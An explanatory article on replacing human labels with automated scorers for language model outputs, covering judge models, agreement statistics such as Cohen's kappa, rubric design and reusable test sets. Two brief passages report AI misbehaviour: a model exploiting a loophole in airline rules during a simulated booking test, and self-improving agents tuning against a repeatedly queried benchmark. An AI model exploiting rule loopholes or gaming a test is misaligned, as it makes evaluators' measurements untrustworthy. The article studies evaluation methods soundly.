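# Automated scoring of language model outputs in place of human labels

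## What does it mean to replace human labels with automated scores?

Automated scoring of language model outputs uses a computer program or a second model to assign the labels that human reviewers would otherwise assign. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. People who build products on one need to know how often its replies are correct, safe or useful, and they need to check again each time a developer changes an instruction or switches to a newer model. Evidently AI's *LLM evaluation*, a guide by a maker of evaluation software, gives the usual reason for automating: human labels are the most reliable, but they are expensive, and no team can review thousands of outputs after every edit.

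### From one reviewer to a scorer

Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot. A customer asks "What is your return policy?" and the chatbot replies that customers can send items back within 30 days. That reply is an *output*. A reviewer at the shop reads it and marks it "pass".

The reviewer judged the output on a *criterion*, the property being assessed, which here was factual correctness. Politeness would be a different criterion, and a rude but accurate reply would fail on politeness and pass on correctness. A *human label* is a person's verdict on one output, given under written instructions. The instructions are often a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with rules for deciding whether an output meets each one, such as "fail any reply that gives the wrong time limit" or "pass a reply that omits the exceptions for sale items". The shop may also keep a *reference answer*, an answer it knows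 to be acceptable, for the reviewer to compare with new ones. Evidently AI's example of a reference answer to this question is "You can return items within 30 days."

Say the reviewer marks 200 replies and passes 170. The *pass rate*, the share of outputs that pass, is 85%. Then a developer rewrites the chatbot's instructions, and the 200 labels apply only to the old version. To avoid labeling a new set by hand, the shop uses a *scorer*, which is any procedure that takes a model's output and returns a label or number without a person reading it. The scorer might search each reply for the string "30 days", or send the reply and the rubric to another language model and ask for a verdict. Either method can mark 10,000 replies overnight and do it again after the next edit.

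### What the score estimates

The shop still wants to know the *true pass rate*, the share of outputs that people would pass if they read every one. It now uses the share of outputs that the scorer passes as an estimate of this rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, put this in symbols. Let θ be the true pass rate and p̂ the share of test outputs that the scorer passes. Let q₁ be the scorer's *sensitivity*, the share of human-passed outputs that it also passes, and q₀ its *specificity*, the share of human-failed outputs that it also fails. On average, then,

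p̂ = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)·(1 − q₀).

The first term is the share of outputs that are good and pass the scorer, and the second is the share that are bad but pass anyway. Lee and colleagues use q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 as an example. If people would pass half of the chatbot's replies, this scorer passes 45% + 15% = 60% of them. If people would pass 90%, it passes 81% + 3% = 84%. So the scorer overestimates the pass rate of a bad chatbot and underestimates that of a good one. In the first case, scoring more replies reduces the random variation around 60% but doesn't move the expected result closer to 50%.

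When the true pass rate is 75%, the same scorer's estimate is exactly right on average because its errors cancel out. Out of 1,000 replies, it rejects 75 good ones (*false rejects*) and accepts 75 bad ones (*false accepts*). An automated scorer can therefore estimate a pass rate well even when its scores for individual outputs are unreliable.

The labels also depend on which people provide them. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree, or that a rule set in advance resolves their disagreements. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much the choice of people can matter. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. One model's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' pooled ratings were reliable, so they were not answering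 at random, and a panel of three experts predicted those ratings no better than the model did. The two groups apparently wanted different things from a summary. Likewise, a company that gets its labels from lawyers and one that gets them from customers could have different true pass rates for identical replies, and a scorer that estimates one rate well might be useless for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) accordingly includes a checklist for evaluation reports, which covers stating what quantity is being estimated and whether the published figure is raw or corrected.

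Human labels can also be wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) treats both human annotators and models as classifiers that estimate how common a behaviour is, each with its own error rates. In practice, a team chooses a set of labels to treat as correct, usually from careful reviewers using a good rubric, and measures all other labels and scores against them.

### Two families of scorer

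A *code-based scorer* applies fixed rules, such as a string comparison, a length limit or a database check. A *model-based scorer* uses a trained model. This may be an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, or a classifier, such as one trained to recognise insults. It is now most often a *judge model*, a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. A more recent type is the decision model, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes as a classifier-like alternative that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation.

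*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares scoring by code with scoring by models. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Models can handle free text and nuance, but they cost more, vary from run to run and need checking against human graders. In an example from Langfuse's *Evaluation*, documentation from another software vendor, that also fits the returns chatbot, code can check that a reply contains the word "refund", but not that the reply explains the refund policy correctly.

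Other guides divide the field differently. Evidently AI names two types of automated evaluation, with and without "ground truth", meaning with and without reference answers. Dral and Samuylova, who created the Evidently software, call reference-based and reference-free evaluation the "two main evaluation workflows", and then a little further on they also sort the methods into deterministic and model-based. There is no conflict in this, because the two divisions cross. The returns chatbot supplies an example for every combination:

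| | Compares with a reference answer | Uses no reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Code-based** | A program checks that the reply contains "30 days", the limit in the stored answer | A program checks that the reply has fewer than 100 words |
| **Model-based** | A judge model decides whether the reply means the same as the stored answer | A judge model decides whether the reply is polite |

The columns show what a team has to prepare and where the scorer can run. Reference-based scorers are mostly used in testing because someone must write the reference answers, and nobody has written them for the questions live customers ask. The rows show what produces the verdict, which is more useful for judging how good an estimate the score is because it affects the kinds of errors the scorer makes. A string check that misses "thirty days" misses it every time, and a developer can read the rule to see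 why. A judge model will probably recognise "thirty days" but may pass a fluent reply that states the wrong limit, and a developer can't trace that error to a line of code.

### From essay grading to judge models

Automated scoring is older than language models. In the 1960s Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, began work on grading school essays by computer. The program measured surface features of an essay, such as its length, and combined them to predict the grade that human readers would give. Essay scoring later became a business, and critics objected that if the computer rewards surface features, teachers will teach pupils to produce them, a concern that applies to every automated scorer since.

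Machine translation researchers took up the idea in 2002 because human evaluation was expensive. It could take months, and the work could not be reused once the translation system changed. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed an "automated understudy" to skilled human judges. BLEU is code-based and reference-based. It counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with one or more human translations of the same text, and penalises translations that are too short. To test it, the team at IBM collected translations of Chinese news from three commercial programs and two people, and asked twenty human judges to rate a sample from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five sources in the same order as the judges who rated fluency.

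BLEU's designers claimed less for it than many later users did. They wrote that it needed to match human judgement only on average over a whole test collection, and that scores for single sentences would often diverge. The same human translator scored 0.35 against four reference translations and 0.26 against two, so a BLEU score is not a pass rate and is meaningful mainly for comparing systems on the same test.

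Word overlap works badly when many different answers are acceptable, as they are for most things people ask a chatbot. Researchers first replaced word matching with comparisons of embeddings. Then, in 2023, many began asking a large language model (LLM) to judge the answers directly. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, points out that the prompt for such a model looks much like the guidelines for a human rater. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). That paper compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. They agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, and this result did much to make judge models respectable. However, the votes were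 choices between two answers, so the 80% doesn't show how closely GPT-4 would estimate the pass rate of a shop's chatbot.

### Where the comparison with human labelling breaks down

Even an automated scorer that agrees with people as often as people agree with each other does not behave like an additional human labeler, because its mistakes are distributed differently.

If 800 of the chatbot's 1,000 replies are good, a reviewer who misjudges one reply in twenty at random fails 40 good replies and passes 10 bad ones. These errors partly offset each other, so the measured pass rate is 77% instead of 80%. If two more reviewers make independent errors at the same rate and the majority decides, a label is wrong only when at least two of the three misjudge the same reply. That happens about 0.7% of the time, and the measured pass rate is then roughly 79.6%.

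Now suppose the string check scores the 1,000 replies, and 60 of the good ones spell out "thirty days". The check fails those 60 every time it runs. If the next version of the chatbot writes numbers as words more often, the check may fail 600 good replies. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) uses the standard terms *random error*, for error that varies unpredictably from item to item, and *systematic error*, for error that departs from the intended meaning in a consistent way. Averaging reduces only random error.

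A panel of different judge models looks like a way out, on the theory that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the theory on nine models from seven families. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of effective votes:

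effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of any two. With φ = 0 nine judges are worth nine votes. Kohli measured 0.39 on the main dataset, which makes them worth 2.2, and the formula caps a panel of any size at about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, where independent errors would have given about 0.02%.

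Larger panels do little better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion about as accurately as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly drawn human labels on three language tasks, and about 1.5 when the task was to spot toxic comments. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three judge models the cases that a decision model called Jev had got wrong with the most confidence. The judges repeated Jev's mistake in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. Better models may not fix this, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

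Human reviewers are not fully independent either. Everyone who works from a badly worded rubric is liable to misapply it in the same way, and some replies are hard for anybody to judge. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human labels is worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That may be too high, because the calculation drew labels at random from the pooled answers and so lost any habit that one annotator carried from item to item. People and models differ in degree, by about a factor of two on these figures. A systematic error has the advantage of being stable, so a team can measure it on a small sample of human labels and correct for it. If the error affects two versions of a chatbot equally, the comparison between them may still be valid, which is what Papineni and colleagues were relying on.

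Some automated scores check what an output does instead of standing in for a reader's label. A *unit test* is a small program that runs another program and checks the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability, gives a model real problem reports from Python projects and then runs each project's unit tests. A solution passes only if it fixes the fault and breaks nothing else, which a person reading the code could only guess. Chatbots that take actions also need this kind of check. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a booking assistant that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". The assistant succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database, and a reader can't tell that from the transcript. For the shop, the equivalent check is whether the refund went through.

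In these cases, a reader's label would be only a rough estimate of what the test establishes directly. But people still decide what the test should check, and they can decide badly. Anthropic's engineers report that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's rules during a simulated booking task and used it to get the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen. The test counted this as a failure, though a reviewer with the customer's interests in mind might well have passed it.

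## When is a criterion clear enough to automate?

A scorer can replace human labels only if people would mostly agree on those labels. Anthropic's engineers suggest testing whether two experts, working independently, reach the same pass or fail verdict. The shop with the returns chatbot could do this in an afternoon by having two reviewers separately label the same 100 replies using the same rubric. They will rarely disagree about whether a reply gives the 30-day limit. But when they judge helpfulness, one may pass a short, correct answer that the other fails for leaving out the returns address. No scorer can match both reviewers when they disagree, and one built from the first reviewer's labels will measure how well replies fit that reviewer's taste.

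A criterion scored by code also needs to be clear enough for experts to agree on the verdict. Anthropic's engineers warn that a task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location. The tests give the same verdict every time they run, but two experts who had read only the task could disagree about whether a working script in another folder should fail.

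### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two reviewers label 100 replies for helpfulness, with these results:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A fails** | 10 | 10 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of replies that get the same label from both, here (70 + 10) / 100 = 0.80. That sounds good, but each reviewer passes 80 of the 100 replies, and two people who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree often. Both would pass a reply with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the reviewers got beyond that:

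κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table also shows why the raw agreement rate of 0.80 makes the reviewers look more consistent than they were. Of the 30 replies that at least one reviewer failed, they agreed on only 10.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google, tells teams to aim for a kappa of at least 0.61 and to treat anything lower as a sign that the rubric is too vague. That is reasonable as a rough target, but a lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean the rubric is vague, because kappa also depends on how common passes are. Suppose each reviewer misjudges one reply in ten at random. They then agree on 82% of replies however good the chatbot is. If half of the replies are good, chance agreement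 is 0.50 and kappa is 0.64. If 95% are good, each reviewer passes 86%, chance agreement rises to 0.76 and kappa drops to 0.25. The reviewers and the rubric are the same in both cases, but a team following Google's rule would rewrite the rubric unnecessarily in the second.

The low kappa is still informative because it reflects a real problem with the labels, though it doesn't identify the cause. When only 5% of replies are bad, about two thirds of such a reviewer's "fail" labels are on good replies.

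Some researchers switch to another statistic when one label dominates. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026), in which three annotators with medical expertise checked 30 questions, reports Gwet's AC1. For two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. For the 100 replies in the table, chance agreement is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.71. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that every label is equally likely by chance, gives 0.60. The same labels can therefore score 0.375, 0.60 or 0.71, so a threshold is meaningless without a named statistic. Publishing the four counts is safer.

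Raw agreement figures also need careful reading, because unanimity among three annotators is a stricter measure than agreement between two. In *VideoWeaver* (2026), a study of AI-made long videos, three annotators gave yes/no labels to 200 cases and were unanimous on 67% of them. In the other cases, two annotators gave the same label and the third differed, so one of the three pairs still agreed. On average, two annotators therefore agreed about 78% of the time.

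### Three causes of disagreement

A careless reviewer may skim a reply, miss the sentence with the time limit, and choose a label they would change if they looked again. More reviewers, or a second look, will remove most of these errors. A Chrome for Developers guide suggests a check in which the same reviewer relabels a random 10% of the items a week later without seeing the first labels. The guide treats any mismatch as proof of an unstable rubric, though a tired reviewer would produce mismatches too. It also asks for a written reason with every label, which helps to distinguish careless errors from problems with the rubric.

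Even attentive people disagree about a vague criterion. In Google's example, one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another takes it to mean bright colours. *Autorubric* (2026) shows how much agreement can vary between criteria in a single rubric. In a second annotation pass over 50 items, done using the criteria definitions but without access to the original labels, kappa was 0.87 for naturalness, 0.62 for factual accuracy and 0.51 for response length. The disagreements over accuracy were typically about whether an omission counted as a factual gap. Adding one sentence to the rubric can settle that kind of dispute. The shop's rubric, for example, already includes an instruction to pass a reply that omits the exceptions for sale items.

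hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a widely read guide for engineers, describes the repair. Annotators label the same examples separately, then meet over the ones they disagreed about and ask what rule would make the next such decision clear. They add the rule, relabel the affected examples, and leave whatever remains to a domain expert, who records the reason.

Other disagreements remain because the question has more than one defensible answer. If a customer asks for a refund on day 34 and a shop's chatbot replies, "The 30-day period has ended, so we can't offer a refund," some people will find the reply clear and others will find it cold, and neither group has misread it. The shop could get its reviewers to agree by adding a rule that every refusal must include an apology. That works if the criterion is the shop's house style, which the shop is entitled to decide, but not if the label is meant to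 record whether customers feel politely treated, because the rule replaces that question with the easier one of whether the reply contains an apology.

It is hard to tell from agreement figures alone whether a disagreement comes from ambiguity in the task or a failure of the model. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) argues that these figures mix the two, and so penalise models for differences that are not errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some evidence for this. Across 14 studies, it found that agreement between models and human annotators fell sharply on texts that divided people, and that the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The paper infers that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. That is plausible, but a difficult text with one right answer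 would divide people and models in the same way.

### Splitting a vague criterion into questions

The usual treatment for a word like "helpful" is to replace it with several yes/no questions. For the returns chatbot they might be:

- Does the reply answer the question the customer asked?
- Does it state the 30-day limit?
- Does it explain how to start a return?
- Does everything in it match the shop's written policy?

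Each question still needs a rule for partial cases. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces a strict rule in which even a minor inaccuracy means "no". If the question is whether every sentence addresses the reader as "you", the text fails if a single sentence doesn't. Some questions are less definite. One of Anthropic's sample checks for a support agent is whether it "showed empathy for customer's frustration", which is narrower than "helpful", but two reviewers could still easily disagree about it.

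Splitting seems to improve agreement. *LMUnit* (2024), which introduced a model trained to score answers against such questions, reports that human annotators agreed with each other much more when they had explicit criteria. But the answers to the separate questions then have to be combined into an overall verdict. If a reply must pass all four questions, and each independently passes 95% of replies, only 81% will pass overall. If the shop averages the answers instead, a missing returns address counts as much as a false statement about the law. *LMUnit* reports results that show the effect of weighting on RewardBench, a test of how well scorers predict which of two answers people prefer. A single general question got 91.6% of the pairs right, an unweighted set of questions got 90.5%, and a weighted set got 93.5%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the weights were fitted on half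 of the same test.

People also judge qualities that no question on the list covers, and give almost no weight to some that are on it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) examined 102 checklist items that had lowered a scorer's agreement with people's overall ratings, and found on manual review that more than 85% of them looked usable. A list of sensible questions can therefore be easy to apply consistently and still be a poor measure of what people meant by "helpful".

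Some qualities belong to an answer as a whole. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, sometimes as whole answers and sometimes one sentence at a time, with three physicians rating each answer. Rating by sentence raised agreement on medical correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9 (Randolph's kappa) but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a claim about a dose on its own, but the relevance of a sentence depends on the rest of the answer. Agreement on whether the answer disclosed risks was poor either way, perhaps because physicians have to notice what is missing. Part of the gain on correctness may be an artefact, because Randolph's kappa does not adjust for how common each label is, and two physicians who find nearly every sentence correct will agree on nearly every sentence. Rating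 by sentence also took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer rather than 239.

### Pass/fail labels and longer scales

hamel.dev argues strongly against scoring a single criterion from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, as many teams prefer to do, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 is unclear, annotators choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and detecting a real change takes more data. Its companion guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, asks the expert for a pass or fail and a written critique, which records nuance that the label leaves out. In one example, an assistant passes for cancelling a flight as the customer asked, but the critique says it should have asked for confirmation first. To track gradual progress, a team can use a yes/no check for each expected fact and count how many a reply includes, say four out of five.

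The experimental evidence for two-level scoring is weaker than the advice to use it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared human labels with those of three judge models. Reducing the scoring levels from three to two raised agreement from roughly 0.55 to 0.73 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones. But random guessing between equally common labels would score 0.33 with three labels and 0.50 with two, so a rise of about that size might come simply from having fewer labels.

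Long scales seem to have more points than are useful. Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue (2026), in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, chose a scale of 0 to 2 because of a result from ELITR-Bench, a test of meeting assistants. GPT-4 graded answers in that test out of 10, but when compared with human scores, its grades fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings by 12 people and six models on three scales, and found that people and models agreed most on 0 to 5 and least on 0 to 10. Bologna and colleagues merged their five-point ratings into three because the difference between "agree" and "partially agree" added variation but nothing useful.

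Pass/fail labels hide where each reviewer set the bar. Two reviewers might rank all 100 replies in exactly the same order and still disagree on twenty of them because one is stricter. Scores on a scale would show how much they agree. Pass/fail labels also miss any improvement that doesn't cross the bar, so a chatbot's pass rate stays at 85% when its passing replies go from adequate to excellent. *VideoWeaver* sensibly uses yes/no labels to find out what is going wrong, and has people rank the finished videos to find out which system is best. Pass/fail labels suit a shop that has to decide whether a reply may go to a customer, provided the rubric contains examples from just above and just below the bar.

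### Criteria that change during labelling

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that reviewers often work out what they want as they go. They had built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model proposes criteria and writes several candidate scorers for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the scorers that best match those marks. Nine practitioners who had built language model products each used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The sample task was to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags.

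Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they accepted those in which most items were proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the rule about hashtags in different ways. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted Nike left out altogether, while another wanted it included without the symbol. Both received the same code, which searched for the "#" character and suited only the second participant. Another participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, so a reviewer can score well on self-agreement by repeating an early mistake.

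The two examples seem to me — no, to any reader of the study — different in kind.

The hashtag rule was vague from the start, which became clear when people read outputs. With the proper nouns, people shifted the standard towards what the model happened to produce, and they might not have done so with a better model. Pass rates from before and after such a change are not comparable unless someone relabels the earlier outputs.

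Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare their participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they grade a pile of assignments. Their study can't establish this, because participants had less than an hour and few chances to revise, and most worked on a task they had not chosen. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same people rated ideas in two waves. Some control ideas appeared in both waves, so the researchers could subtract each person's change on the controls from their later ratings. The shop could do the same by mixing 20 old replies into every new batch. This would catch a reviewer who has become stricter overall, but might miss one who now cares about different things.

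hamel.dev turns criteria drift into a working rule: read at least 30 outputs and take free notes on them before writing a detailed rubric. Its example is a support agent that correctly passes refund requests to a human, where only reading the conversations reveals how frustrating customers find the process. The guide is not independent support for the 2024 study, because Shankar teaches the course it grew out of.

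### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Even when a criterion is settled, a reviewer can find it hard to choose between two labels. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for items that a rater could reasonably rate in more than one way. This may happen because context is missing or the property is incompletely defined. Most labelling tasks still require a single answer, which they call *forced choice*. The alternative is a *response set*, in which the rater selects every answer that could reasonably apply.

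Making raters choose a single label loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. Every rater might think only the label they chose is reasonable, or half of the 60% might think both labels are reasonable and have happened to pick "not toxic". "Toxic" is a reasonable label to 40% of raters in the first case and 70% in the second. A moderator who removes anything that most people could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second, yet the recorded labels are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal which sets of answers raters find reasonable only if the task tells raters what to do when several answers fit.

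This affects which judge model a team picks, because models and people may break such ties differently. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating against forced-choice labels sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their own method selected. The existing datasets held only forced-choice labels from people, so the researchers simulated the human response sets, varying how often a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range for this on the models' behaviour. The gap could therefore reach 31% if people resolve ties in certain ways, but measuring how often they do would require real response sets from people.

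Their first recommendation, which takes little effort, is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. This instruction gives "maybe" a single meaning, unlike the middle value that hamel.dev warns against. A 3 out of 5 can mean that the reply is mediocre or that the reviewer is unsure or bored.

A more basic objection to pursuing agreement is that it discards legitimate differences of opinion. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) traces this objection to Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real differences in interpretation, and to Davani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that majority voting can erase differences between annotators. The paper extends the point to experts. Chrome for Developers recommends such a vote, merging three experts' labels into one majority label that becomes the "ground truth". If one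 expert speaks for customers who find the chatbot cold, and the other two always outvote that expert, the final labels won't reflect the complaint. hamel.dev goes further and advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single expert as a "benevolent dictator". That is defensible when the company sets the standard, as it does for its returns policy, but much harder to defend for a label like "toxic", which is supposed to describe how a varied public would react.

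The main answer to this problem is to store the distribution of labels, so that a reply's record reads "six of ten passed it" instead of "pass". Guerdan and colleagues' results give this some support. Among the measures that used forced-choice labels, the best compared the full distributions of human and model answers. It did nearly as well as response sets until about 20% to 30% of the raters who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Storing distributions costs more, since the shop now needs ten labels per reply instead of one. Even ten labels give an imprecise estimate, because a reply that 60% of customers would pass will often get five or seven passes.

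Stored distributions also matter because "true pass rate" can mean more than one thing. Suppose 60% of customers would pass each of the chatbot's 1,000 replies. The true pass rate is 100% if a reply counts as good when most customers pass it, but 60% if the rate is the chance that a random customer passes a random reply. A shop that kept only the majority labels can calculate only the first number.

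## What makes a test set reusable, and when does reuse pay?

When the shop's developer rewrote the chatbot's instructions, the 200 human labels no longer applied, but the 200 customer questions were as useful as before. A *reusable test set* is a fixed collection of inputs, with or without reference answers, that can be used to score many versions of a system. How much human work each new version needs depends on what the shop stored with the questions.

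### What carries over to a new version

The shop can store the customers' questions, reference answers, executable tests (such as a check that the refund reached the database) and the human labels on old replies. It can reuse all of these to score a new version except the labels, because each label applies to only one reply. Suppose a reviewer passed "You can return items within 30 days", and the new version answers the same question with "You can return items within 30 days, and we pay the postage." If the shop doesn't pay postage, the new reply should fail, but nobody could tell that from the old label. A reference answer or a test describes what any acceptable reply must do, so it also applies to replies that don't exist yet. The shop can still use the old labels to check a scorer, by having it grade the same old replies and counting how often its verdicts differ from the reviewer's.

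A person or a model still has to compare each new answer with the reference, because an answer can state the same fact in different words. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) used queries from the Bing search engine's logs and, for each query, a list of facts that a good answer should contain. When a language model only matched answers against the lists, its scores for whole systems agreed better with those of human assessors than when it also wrote the lists. If a team can pay people for only one of the two jobs, writing the lists looks like the better choice, and it only has to be done once. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) contains a similar plan, in which assessors judge the first round of systems and automated scorers judge systems built later.

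### Choosing the items

In the Google white paper *Evaluating Large Language Models*, Sigler and Xue (2025) tell developers to build a test set that mirrors the traffic they expect from real users. Anthropic's engineers suggest starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. Both are good advice, but the two kinds of test set give different pass rates. Say 90% of the shop's questions are easy and the chatbot passes 98% of them, while the other 10% are hard and it passes half. The true pass rate is 93.2%. On a test set in which half the questions are hard, the same chatbot scores 74%. A set built from failures is good for finding faults, and the shop can still use it to estimate the pass rate for all customers by weighting the results for easy and hard questions by their share of real traffic.

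The set also needs both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Anthropic's engineers learned this when they tested web search in their Claude app. They wanted the model to search for the weather but to answer "who founded Apple?" from what it already knew. A model that searched for everything would have scored well on a test containing only the first kind of question. Similarly, a shop chatbot that grants every refund would get full marks on a set with refund requests from day 20 but none from day 34.

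Each task should come with a known working solution that passes the scorer. This proves that the task is possible and that the scorer accepts at least one right answer. If a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic's engineers suspect the task before the model. A known bad output is also useful, because the working solution alone can't expose a scorer that passes everything.

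Adding questions to a test set can change the pass rate of an unchanged chatbot. If the chatbot passes 170 of 200 questions, or 85%, and the shop adds 50 harder ones, of which the chatbot passes 30, the pass rate falls to 80%. Dral and Samuylova therefore warn against comparing scores from different versions of a test set. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI testing bodies, also recommends using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system compared. The shop should record the versions of the test set, rubric and scorer next to each score. When it changes one of them, it should score the current chatbot with both the old and new versions.

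### Holding some items back

Tuning against a test set inflates the scores on it, even if the set is well built. Suppose the developer writes 20 versions of the instructions, all with a true pass rate of 80%, and tries each on the 200 questions. If luck affects each version independently, the best will score about 85% on average. In practice the best score would be lower, because different versions tend to fail the same questions, but it would still be partly luck. On held-out questions, which the developer never uses for tuning, the same version would score around 80%.

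It is less clear how much reusing a test set distorts results in practice. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the usual error formulas stop applying once developers choose models by their test scores, but it also cites reassuring evidence. Researchers who collected fresh data for well-known image tests found that absolute scores shifted but the improvement from older to newer models largely remained, and an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little severe overfitting. In those cases, it was mostly people who submitted the models. For AI agents that modify themselves and query the same test repeatedly, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which the agents adopted changes that didn't really help. It proposes returning only a yes or no for each change, which gives the agent less to tune against,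 and strictly limiting the overall chance of error.

### How a test set wears out

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Each model received a few solved examples and a question from a public test, and was allowed to keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test with their reference answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

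The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and from first to last of the four. This overstates the effect of leakage, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17%, but only about 20% of the items could still earn credit, so it had solved roughly 86% of those. Some of these may have leaked too, because the researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced it almost exactly. The test therefore can't show how good ERNIE is at school mathematics.

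Tests made from public material are especially likely to leak into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on that benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because faulty tests were rejecting correct solutions. One leaked copy may not matter much. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment in which test answers were deliberately added to a model's training data between 4 and 144 times. The effect grew with repetition and could fade as training continued.

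Keeping the items private reduces the risk. NIST, the US standards agency, launched a testing programme (2026) that runs models on data their developers never see. The shop's questions are already private, and a leak is more likely to start when a developer pastes a failed question and its reference answer into the chatbot's instructions as an example.

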